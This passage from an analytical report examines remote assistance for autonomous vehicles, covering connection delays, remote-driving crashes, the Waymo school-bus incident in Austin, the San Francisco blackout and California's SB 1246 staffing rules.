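| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m | 4.9 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 23.7 m | 24.6 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 8.7 m | 14.5 m | 154 m | 160 m |

The vehicle's braking distance is additional to this distance. The delays are also medians, so half of all transmissions take longer. Waymo did not give a worst-case delay, although Markey asked for one.

Given these numbers, a worker cannot drive the vehicle remotely at 65 mph, or answer any question whose answer it needs within the next 150 metres. A worker can still answer other questions, approve plans and propose paths at that speed, but only if the vehicle can slow down, stop or carry on safely when no answer comes. Aurora has made it a safety requirement that, if nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A worker can safely change the destination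 at any speed, because the vehicle doesn't need the new destination within the next few seconds.

At 10 mph, remote driving is possible but needs a lot of empty space. Someone who is already driving does not need five seconds to react, but even if we allow only one, the car travels about 5.8 metres before it starts to brake. That might be acceptable in an empty car park but is far too much beside a crowded pavement. At 2 mph, the car travels 1.2 metres before braking. But if the worker looks away for five seconds, even a car at 2 mph moves its own length, so a nudge should have a limit on distance as well as speed.

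Five seconds is also probably too little time to think in an emergency. Koopman suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that a person who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. A car at 65 mph travels 1.3 kilometres in 45 seconds.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly because the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer than from the US centres. That would be a serious problem for remote driving, but for advice it lengthens the whole exchange only from 5.3 to 5.5 seconds, or about 4%. The report also questions whether these workers know American road rules well enough, which is a better reason for concern because about half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence.

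The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent limit for remote assistance, in research or in federal rules, so each company has in effect set its own. Nuro's one-way delay was 200 milliseconds. May Mobility's was usually 100 to 140 but could reach 500, and Zoox's worst case was 333. Motional's was 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the worker and 80 on the way back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Aurora's matters little because its trucks don't depend on a prompt answer, but Tesla's would have been the most useful because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive remotely.

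### Three crashes at low speed

Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them from filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and a remote worker took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another worker drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a car needed help to leave a dead-end street in Houston, and the worker reversed it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

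All three speeds are within Tesla's limit. The Houston crash caused only property damage, so the limit may well have kept the harm down there. Latency alone probably doesn't explain any of the crashes, because fences, barricades and tree stumps don't move. It seems more likely that the workers couldn't see enough or misjudged the space, which a faster connection wouldn't necessarily fix.

A safety monitor was behind the wheel in both of the earlier crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. So someone who could see the road directly handed control to a remote worker who saw it through a camera feed. An authority table could forbid such handovers by giving control to whoever is in the driver's seat, if that person is fit to drive.

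Crash reports cover only collisions, so every remote intervention they describe ended in one, as Electrek remarks. Nobody outside Tesla can work out how dangerous remote driving is without also knowing how many times its staff drove a car remotely and nothing happened.

### Commands instead of a steering wheel

A company might avoid the awkwardness of remote driving by giving its staff buttons that each order a whole manoeuvre. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed such an interface for a tablet. The worker sees the scene from behind and above the car and picks a command such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" or "Progress Slowly". The ADS does the steering and braking. The worker can also draw a route on a map or mark an object as harmless. A separate control switches to a steering wheel and pedals.

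The prototype had 175 screens and covered three situations: police cars blocking the road, a junction with heavy traffic, and a static obstacle such as a fallen tree. Fourteen experts tried it over video calls that lasted 90 minutes on average. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in an army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. They resolved each situation with several different commands and talked through what they were doing.

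Thirteen of the fourteen experts thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. The other thought it could work only where every vehicle on the road is autonomous. On a usability questionnaire where 1 is the best score and 7 the worst, the prototype averaged 2.78, against 2.82 for a benchmark drawn from 21 other studies. It did better than the benchmark on usefulness (2.36 against 2.80) but worse on information quality (3.46 against 3.02), so the experts often couldn't find or understand what they needed to know.

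The experts' complaints are more useful than the scores to anyone writing rules. Several wanted "Progress Slowly" clarified, and one asked whether the car would creep forward and stop or cover a fixed distance. Training can't answer that until somebody defines the order. Another expert objected that a drawn path is static in a dynamic world. One misread the indicator that shows who has control and thought control had passed to the passenger.

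Participants disagreed most about the busy junction. Four preferred a steering wheel there because they wanted the car to respond at once and to be able to change their minds if, say, a motorcycle appeared. But delays in the remote connection also leave the least margin for error at a junction with moving traffic. One participant guessed that commands would cover seven cases in ten and that the rest would need manual driving. In those remaining cases, under the rules of most of the seven companies, the car would have to wait or someone would have to travel to it.

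Tener and Lanir also suggest that the worker should be able to lift a logical constraint, such as a solid line that stops the car from passing an animal in the road, but should not be able to send the car into a wall.

The study can't show that commands are safer or quicker than remote driving, because nobody drove remotely for comparison. The prototype also used only still images with clickable areas, so participants couldn't judge the speed of other traffic or see a command go wrong. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that commands may not save time, because the worker may still have to watch until the car has finished the manoeuvre.

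### Does the person who answers share the driving?

The companies treat remote workers as responsible for safety when they drive a vehicle, but not when they only assist it. Phil Koopman, the safety engineer who thinks a computer driver should have the same duty of care as a human driver, disagrees.

Koopman argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that what matters is whether the worker's decision can harm someone on the road, not whether there is a steering wheel. His main example is from January 2024, when a remote worker gave a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco an incorrect command and it entered a junction on a red light. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported. We would normally call whoever decided to enter the junction the driver, and Koopman asks what the worker was doing if not driving.

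This case also shows that a worker's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how dangerous a mistake will be. The worker who misread the light was near the bottom, and the mistake put a car in front of crossing traffic. The Tesla worker in Houston was at the top and hit a tree stump at walking pace.

The industry bases its position largely on a document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop autonomous vehicles. AVSC (2023) defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It also says, in a passage that Koopman quotes, that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task).

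There are good reasons for this. Someone who draws a path that the ADS then checks for pedestrians has much less power than someone with a brake pedal, and needs different skills. Waymo also had the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that it follows the AVSC document. But they checked the programme against the industry's own definition, so the audit doesn't show whether that definition is good.

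The word "cannot" in the definition is hard to reconcile with the San Francisco case. The colour of a traffic light is highly safety-critical information, and J3016 counts recognising objects and events as part of the driving task. Either the worker in San Francisco was doing something that the AVSC document excludes from remote assistance, or remote assistance can include safety-critical work.

Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, defends the industry by comparing its remote staff to air traffic controllers, because the staff help the vehicle through ambiguous situations but never steer it. The comparison is apt, but it arguably supports Koopman, since air traffic controllers have some responsibility for safety even though they don't fly the aircraft.

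Koopman's argument has a weak point of its own. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that, in some sense, anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is a driver. That would make a driver of a road worker who waves a robotaxi into a trench. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, offers a better version, which drops the question of who is a driver and sorts people by six jobs instead:

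- An operator continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the vehicle and must step in even if it sends no request.
- A decider answers a specific question or approves a specific plan when the vehicle requests it.
- A responder deals with an open-ended problem, such as a stuck vehicle or the aftermath of a crash.
- A person on standby waits to take up one of the other jobs.
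- A maintainer keeps the vehicle fit for the road.

Each job can be done on site or remotely, and each has its own duties. A decider has to take reasonable care over the answer but, unlike a supervisor, isn't to blame for failing to notice a danger that nobody mentioned. Deciders handle the lowest two rungs of the ladder. Either a decider or a responder may draw a path, depending on whether the vehicle has its own plan or is stuck.

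Koopman argues that the person who answers a vehicle's request shares responsibility, because an answer that can change what the vehicle does affects safety. If the answer can't change anything, the company is wasting money by seeking it. McNamara's letter offers a partial reply, that Waymo's cars sometimes request help for redundancy even when the ADS could confidently proceed. Both men can be right about different requests, since many answers may change nothing but a few decide whether a car enters a junction. The worker may not know which kind of request is on the screen.

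It helps if an authority table separates the answers the ADS can check from those it can't. If a worker draws a path through a gap, the sensors can usually detect a person standing in it. If the ADS requests the colour of a light because its cameras can't make it out, it has little to check the answer against. A wrong answer of that kind also contributed to a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin. Such questions need stronger safeguards than their low rank suggests, perhaps a second worker's agreement or a very slow approach to the junction.

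None of this means that the worker should pay for the damage. Koopman strongly opposes making assistants the main target of blame, because a company could then blame a badly paid employee for the results of its own design. He would hold the manufacturer responsible, but would still require remote staff to have a suitable licence and proper training, and every interaction to be logged. The industry has moved some way towards his position on training. AVSC (2026), published in August, covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance.

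### What the companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked how often remote sessions take place and in what share of them a human changes the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to give the frequency. His office takes this as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests doesn't matter because most resolve themselves, and that competitors could learn from it. May Mobility warned that companies measure these things differently.

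The objection to the raw count of help requests is fair, because a company whose vehicles ask for help at the slightest doubt would look worse than one whose vehicles carry on without asking. Koopman himself warns that pressure to reduce requests can make vehicles less safe. But the objection doesn't apply to the second half of Markey's question, which asked for the share of sessions in which a human changed the plan. That share would show how much the vehicles depend on human judgement, and no company supplied it.

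Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo called the information confidential, and Zoox pointed to its public crash reports. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March 2026. By then, its remote workers had driven one car into a fence and another into a barricade. The public learned of both crashes in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its reports to NHTSA.

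## Deciding when the vehicle may reject remote advice

Six of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey wrote that their ADS can reject a remote worker's advice. Germany requires the vehicle to refuse a supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger people. The companies rely heavily on the ability to refuse when they argue that their remote staff don't drive, but it gives little protection when a worker wrongly answers a question that the vehicle couldn't resolve with its own sensors.

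### How a vehicle tests a suggested path

The companies keep their software secret, but their letters describe the main steps. The system must first confirm that the advice is genuine and current. Nicole DuPuis's letter for May Mobility describes controls that block expired or unauthorised commands. Waymo's workers can open only the tools they are certified to use.

The ADS then works out where the vehicle would be at each moment if it followed the path. It compares this with the position of everything its sensors detect, and with its predictions of where those things will move. In simplified form, the path passes if

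gap(t) ≥ margin, for every moment t of the manoeuvre

where gap(t) is the predicted distance from the vehicle to the nearest object, and the margin is the smallest distance the designers will accept. If the path passes, the ADS accepts it. If the path fails only because of something that will soon have moved on, the ADS delays. If it would go on failing, the ADS rejects it. May Mobility's ADS can also adjust a suggested route.

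In McNamara's example, the car that waited for a cyclist was delaying. The cyclist was not yet on the suggested route, so the car would have accepted the path if it had checked only present positions. The example depends on the car's prediction being right.

An ADS that checks a path just before the vehicle moves will catch a new obstacle, but the worker's judgement of the scene still ages while the car waits. Giving the advice an expiry time deals with this, because the ADS has to request new advice once the old advice expires.

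Tesla's checks, by contrast, verify the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle's systems before a remote worker can drive. They show that the worker can control the car, but not that the path is clear. Steakley doesn't mention a check for obstacles. If Tesla has one, it didn't prevent the crashes into the fence and the barricade.

Christopher Nalevanko writes in Zoox's letter that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". No company can promise that without qualification, because a vehicle can check guidance only against what it has sensed and understood. The ADS tests a path suggested by a remote adviser, but it uses the adviser's answer to a factual question as a fact in later tests. A wrong answer can therefore remove the vehicle's only reason to stay where it is.

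### The question about the school bus

This happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with a 35 mph limit. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop and remain stopped. An empty Waymo heading east was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

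The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the worker answered, another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. The worker answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

A path check was of little use here because, if the lane ahead was clear, the path would have passed and only a traffic rule barred the ADS from taking it. The ADS had stopped correctly, and the worker told it that the rule didn't apply.

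The wording of the question probably made matters worse because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on. "No" can mean either that this is some other vehicle or that the lights are off. NTSB has not explained which the worker meant, or why. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would give the ADS answers it could compare with its own readings. If its cameras strongly suggest a school bus and the worker replies that it isn't one, the disagreement is a reason to remain stopped.

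The worker may also have seen other cars passing and concluded that the bus wasn't loading. That is speculation, but designers should guard against this mistake, because other drivers' behavior is poor evidence of whether a bus is loading. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) cites reports that the Austin school district had recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

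That headline goes further than the NTSB, which has described a mistake that contributed to the incident but has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall fixed a different fault

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, but for another reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its cars had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on.

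In effect, the ADS had two conflicting rules and ranked them wrongly. The fix reversed the ranking, so staying stopped for an active school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way. Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The Austin error came eight weeks later. The car stopped and sent a request, and it moved only after receiving a wrong answer. The recall report describes no change to remote assistance, so the remedy would not stop a worker from giving the same answer again. According to McNamara, when a worker makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining before they return to live requests. This procedure does not clarify the ambiguous question or stop the system from acting on one person's reply.

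Other measures could reduce the need for remote advice. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the district to test the lighting patterns on stop arms, which might help the ADS recognise them without assistance. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school, and that the company refused.

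The violations continued. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NTSB added another, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays.

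NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell how many involved a remote worker. If most were software errors, better detection is the priority, but if many began with a remote worker's wrong reply, Waymo needs to change how it asks questions and what it does with the answers.

Another recall suggests that cars have particular trouble when a rule requires them to stop but nothing is physically in the way. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. In both recalls, at least some of the cars had stopped but then set off too early.

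### The Cruise car that moved without asking

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then moved again without waiting for remote help and dragged her, causing serious further injury. Koopman explains that the movement was meant to make the scene safer, but the software did not account for a trapped pedestrian.

There is a strong argument for requiring human approval before the vehicle moves after a collision. The ADS may have misjudged its surroundings, and outward-facing sensors on the roof and sides may not detect a person under the floor. Moving by mistake can kill someone, which is worse than the delay that usually results from staying put unnecessarily.

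Waiting for a remote worker can be dangerous, not just slow, because a car that stays in a fast lane may cause a second crash before the worker has understood the scene. This is presumably why Waymo's cars don't depend on approval. McNamara writes that an alert to confirm a collision should reach a worker in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS will pull over with or without the confirmation. Read literally, that would permit the kind of movement that injured the woman in San Francisco, unless some other check prevented it.

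A Waymo collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 went differently. A car braking from 17 mph hit a child, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to NTSB, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. This was a good sequence because a human had looked at the scene before the car moved. But it is unclear from the agency's account whether the ADS was waiting for the worker or had stayed put for some other reason. A regulator should ask Waymo which it was.

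A sensible rule would let the car pull over by itself only when it has positive evidence that nobody is trapped. Requiring approval only when the ADS detects a trapped person isn't enough, because in the Cruise case the software missed the trapped woman. One piece of evidence could be a count of the people near the car. If the sensors tracked three before the impact and can find only two afterwards, the car should stay where it is.

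Human approval has the same weakness here as in Austin. A remote worker who sees no one in the camera feeds may report that the car is clear, even though no camera shows the space underneath. Relying on the worker would not fix the software's blind spot, because the worker has it too.

### Traffic rules and solid objects

Tener and Lanir propose that a remote worker may lift a logical constraint but not a physical one, which seems to offer a neat way to decide what the vehicle should refuse. In their example of an animal in the road, the solid line is a logical constraint because the car could physically cross it, and the animal is a physical constraint.

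This proposal would have permitted the mistake in Austin. The flashing lights and stop arms were logical constraints because they did not block the Waymo's lane. Tener and Lanir could reply that a worker should lift only constraints that are mistaken or unsuitable, and that these were neither, but the worker who misread them would also have decided whether they were mistaken.

Some traffic rules also guard against physical dangers that a car may not yet be able to see. Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may walk out from in front of it, so the stop signal is not merely logical. Claims Journal reports that in another of the Austin incidents, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

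A better test is whether the ADS can itself check for the danger the rule guards against. A solid line mostly guards against oncoming traffic. On a straight road with a clear view, the sensors can look for that traffic, so a remote worker may reasonably let the car cross the line where the law allows it. On a blind bend they can't, and the car should refuse. The car should also refuse to pass an active school bus, because its sensors can't adequately check for the danger there either. A company's employee also has no legal power to excuse a car from the Texas rule.

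The proposal also needs to distinguish between making an exception to a rule and denying that the rule applies, because the two look alike on a worker's screen. Answering "No" to the Austin question is a denial. It seems like a smaller decision than making an exception, but it let the car proceed just as effectively. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman counts help with the decision to pass a stopped school bus as part of the driving task. An authority table should therefore give such an answer at least the same safeguards as an explicit exception.

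The proposal would rightly have prevented a remote worker from ordering the Cruise car to drive over the woman, because she was a physical obstacle. But the car moved without any such order, and a limit on remote orders doesn't restrict what the software does on its own. An ADS also can't protect an obstacle that it hasn't recognised.

In another respect, the proposal is too strict. Sensors sometimes report an obstacle that doesn't matter, such as the empty bag in SAE International's example, and a worker who can never overrule a physical obstacle can't send the car past it. Tener and Lanir's prototype has an option to mark an object as harmless. That is reasonable for a bag, as long as the car then approaches at walking pace and can still stop, but not for anything the ADS has classified as a possible person.

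### Rules for a specification

Some checks should stay on whatever a remote person orders, including when that person is driving:

- The ADS tests the path for collisions before the vehicle moves and keeps testing it until the manoeuvre ends.
- It brakes for a person or vehicle in the way.
- It rejects commands that have expired or that come from someone without the right certificate.
- After a collision, it holds the vehicle still until there is positive evidence that nobody is trapped.

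Under these rules, a faulty sensor can strand a car even when a remote worker can plainly see that it is safe to move. The company then has to send someone to the car. That person can look under it and along the road, which the remote worker can't do.

The need for a second source depends on how much of the advice the ADS can test.

| Remote input | What the ADS can test | What else it needs before moving |
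|---|---|---|
| "Take this path round the obstacle" | Objects on or near the path | Nothing, if the view is clear |
| "That object is an empty bag" | Its size and movement | Walking pace, and no sign that it could be a person |
| "You may cross the solid line" | Oncoming traffic, if the view is open | A legal basis and a recorded reason |
| "The light is green" | Crossing traffic, but perhaps not the colour | A second source, then a slow entry to the junction |
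| "The bus's signals are off" | Very little | A second source, and no movement if the two disagree |
| "Nobody is under the car" | Whether everyone it tracked before the crash is still in view | A person at the scene, or a camera view of the underside |

A second worker who looks at the same picture adds limited protection, because the picture can mislead both workers. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker answers wrongly once in 100 requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But if half of those mistakes come from glare or a bad camera angle that would mislead anybody, both will be wrong about once in 200, which is only half the risk with one worker.

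It is better to use a source that fails for different reasons, which for a school bus could be a signal from the bus itself. School Bus Fleet reported in October 2026 that HAAS Alert sells a system that lets bus fleets send warnings to approaching vehicles. Such a signal should outweigh a worker's "No", but a missing signal would prove nothing, since many buses won't have the equipment.

While a question is open, the vehicle should stop if it isn't already stationary, and it has to begin early enough. The distance it needs is

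braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At the Austin road's 35 mph limit (15.6 m/s), a car braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop. If the car is closer to the bus than that when it sends its request, it must brake harder, so it should start slowing before sending it.

Once the car has stopped, it must never treat silence as permission to go, and it should not treat the movement of other drivers as permission either. It should wait for a positive sign that the reason for stopping has ended. For a school bus, that means the lights are off and the stop arms have folded in. If waiting is itself dangerous, as on a railway crossing, the car may move the shortest distance that gets it clear, along a path that passes the collision check. The Waymo in Austin had no such reason to hurry and no passenger to delay, so it could have waited until the bus drove away.

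## Keeping remote help available when many vehicles ask at once

A single car that waits behind a stop signal, as the Waymo in Austin should have done, does little harm, but hundreds of cars waiting in the same part of a city do far more. That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's remote workers had the power to send the cars on their way, but they couldn't answer requests fast enough.

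### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At some of them, the ADS asked a worker to confirm before crossing. Waymo had added this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked well enough in smaller outages.

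According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. The software had no fallback for late answers, so some cars waited at dark junctions until an answer came. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

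Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in about 63 cases.

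The city described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the fire, police and emergency management departments. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

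The surge in requests doesn't explain all the trouble. Firefighters had to move a Waymo out of their way at the substation soon after 2:20 pm, hours before the surge. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending a service prevents new trips but leaves the cars on the street, and some presumably still had to cross junctions without working traffic lights to reach the depot.

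Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described a triage system and more training for hotline staff, but SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote workers to vehicles or to say when it would add capacity.

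Marking a blackout region moves a decision from the worker to the ADS. This is sensible if workers nearly always confirmed what the ADS was about to do, but if they often rejected its plan, the change removes a useful check on the nights when junctions are most chaotic. Waymo can use its logs to find out how often workers disagreed with the ADS, and a regulator could request those logs.

### How long a queue takes to clear

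Suppose 70 workers are on duty, each request takes one worker 30 seconds, and 1,000 requests arrive within a minute. Every car needs an answer, and workers take the requests in order of arrival.

clearing time = requests × time per request ÷ workers = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 429 seconds

So the queue lasts just over seven minutes. Cars wait a little over three minutes for an answer on average, and the last ones wait more than six. Roughly 700 of the 1,000 cars wait longer than two minutes, the point at which California's utilities commission counts a stoppage.

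| Change to the example | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Only 35 workers hold the right certificate | 14 minutes |
| 600 workers are on duty | No queue forms |
| The cars send 100 requests instead of 1,000 | No queue forms |

The last two rows have the same effect, but reducing the number of requests is much cheaper, which probably explains Waymo's choice.

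This simple model underestimates the delays in San Francisco. If all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, 70 workers could have answered them in about six minutes, yet the ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's workers also had to serve other cities, and a car that gets past one dark traffic light may meet another a few streets later and rejoin the queue.

Stopped cars also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that pictures of the blackout showed some robotaxis stuck behind others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive may approve a crossing for a car that can't move because the request from the car in front of it is still hundreds of places back in the queue.

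Triage changes who waits, though it doesn't shorten the queue. If 20 of the 1,000 cars are blocking emergency vehicles, workers can answer those 20 within about a minute by taking them first. This only works if those 20 can be identified, and in San Francisco many of the people who knew which cars were in the way were dispatchers on hold. The hotline therefore needs its own staff, who can move a car to the front of the queue.

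### One worker for five cars, or for forty-three

McNamara told Senator Markey that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although each assistant covers fewer in practice because some of the fleet is always parked.

On an ordinary day this may be plenty. If each of 3,000 cars sent one request an hour, 50 would arrive each minute, and handling them at 30 seconds each would keep only 25 workers busy. But this calculation assumes that the requests are independent, and in a blackout they all have the same cause. Waymo plans its staffing from expected mileage and the request rates for each city and time of day, which is a good way to predict demand on a normal day.

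California's legislature instead considered a fixed ratio of remote workers to vehicles. *SB 1246*, a legislative bill analysis, records an amendment that loosened the proposed minimum from one worker for every three passenger vehicles to one for every five. At one to five, a fleet of 3,000 active vehicles would need 600 workers. They could handle the surge in the queue example, but with one request per car per hour, 575 of them would be idle at any given moment.

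The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), written for a hearing on 22 June, recommended deleting the ratio. The committee argued that the technology would improve, that a $5,000 penalty for missing the ratio was too harsh for a new industry, and that legislators should first see how companies coped with the new duty to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. By the next hearing, on 1 July, the bill no longer contained the ratio.

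The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets no ratio, but its summary still describes the old ratio of one to three. The law instead requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that the manufacturer identifies in its own planning. The manufacturer must also have enough staff to respond "immediately" whenever a vehicle or caller requests their support.

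This rule is better than a ratio in one respect, because it covers simultaneous requests rather than fleet size. But the manufacturer chooses the number it has to plan for, and the law doesn't define "immediately". The law also excuses a slow response when a wider telecommunications failure has cut the vehicle's cellular connection, which is fair because the company can't repair a phone network. The company must still send technicians at once when it learns that a car is stuck and blocking traffic, or when an emergency official requests one. But technicians have to travel to each car, so help would be slowest in the kind of disaster where the cars might need it most.

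### Why watching five cars is a different job

Some research supported the one-to-five ratio. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* examines how many automated vehicles one person can supervise. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's summary, they isolated the task of watching vehicles from intervening and driving remotely, and compared people's performance with different numbers of vehicles.

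The best number of vehicles per person was between five and seven. People's awareness of the situation and the quality of their decisions peaked at five. They could handle up to nine for a short time before their performance fell sharply or they failed to intervene when they should have. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistook normal driving for a fault and handed over control unnecessarily. The committee's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of these differences, so five is better treated as a rough guide than as a threshold.

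If the result holds, the bill's original ratio of one to three would have given each worker three vehicles, the number at which workers interfered too much. The committee used the study to argue that ratios higher than one to five are still safe. The study supports this for up to seven vehicles per worker, and briefly for up to nine, but not for 43.

It doesn't show that having one assistant for every 43 cars is dangerous either, because Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides a control centre's work between a fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles, and a remote operator, who deals with one at a time. It cites an argument that one person can't do both jobs at once because each takes too much attention.

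A person who watches vehicles is limited by the number of scenes they can follow, so vehicles per person is the right thing to count. A person who answers requests is limited by how often requests arrive and how long each one takes. That person could serve a hundred cars that rarely need help, but would be too slow for five cars that all sent a request at once, because at 30 seconds per request the fifth would wait two and a half minutes for an answer.

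Workers who answer requests also don't know the scene as well as someone already watching the car would, so thirty seconds may be too short an estimate for a confusing junction. A worker rushing through a long queue may well make more mistakes like the one in Austin.

### When the connection fails

When the queue for remote help is full, the car gets no answer, just as it would if the connection had failed. Markey asked the seven companies how they plan to handle a failed connection.

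| Company | What the vehicle does without a connection |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Can keep operating, and can pull over by itself |
| Motional | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop |
| Nuro | Comes to "a safe state" |
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no answer comes for any reason |
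| May Mobility | Not stated in its letter |
| Tesla | Not stated in its letter |

Aurora's rule is the most useful of these because it covers a missing answer whatever the reason. Waymo had a better plan for a lost connection than for a slow reply. If a car had lost its connection that evening, it should have looked for somewhere to pull over, but a car with a good connection and a long queue of help requests ahead of its own stayed at the junction.

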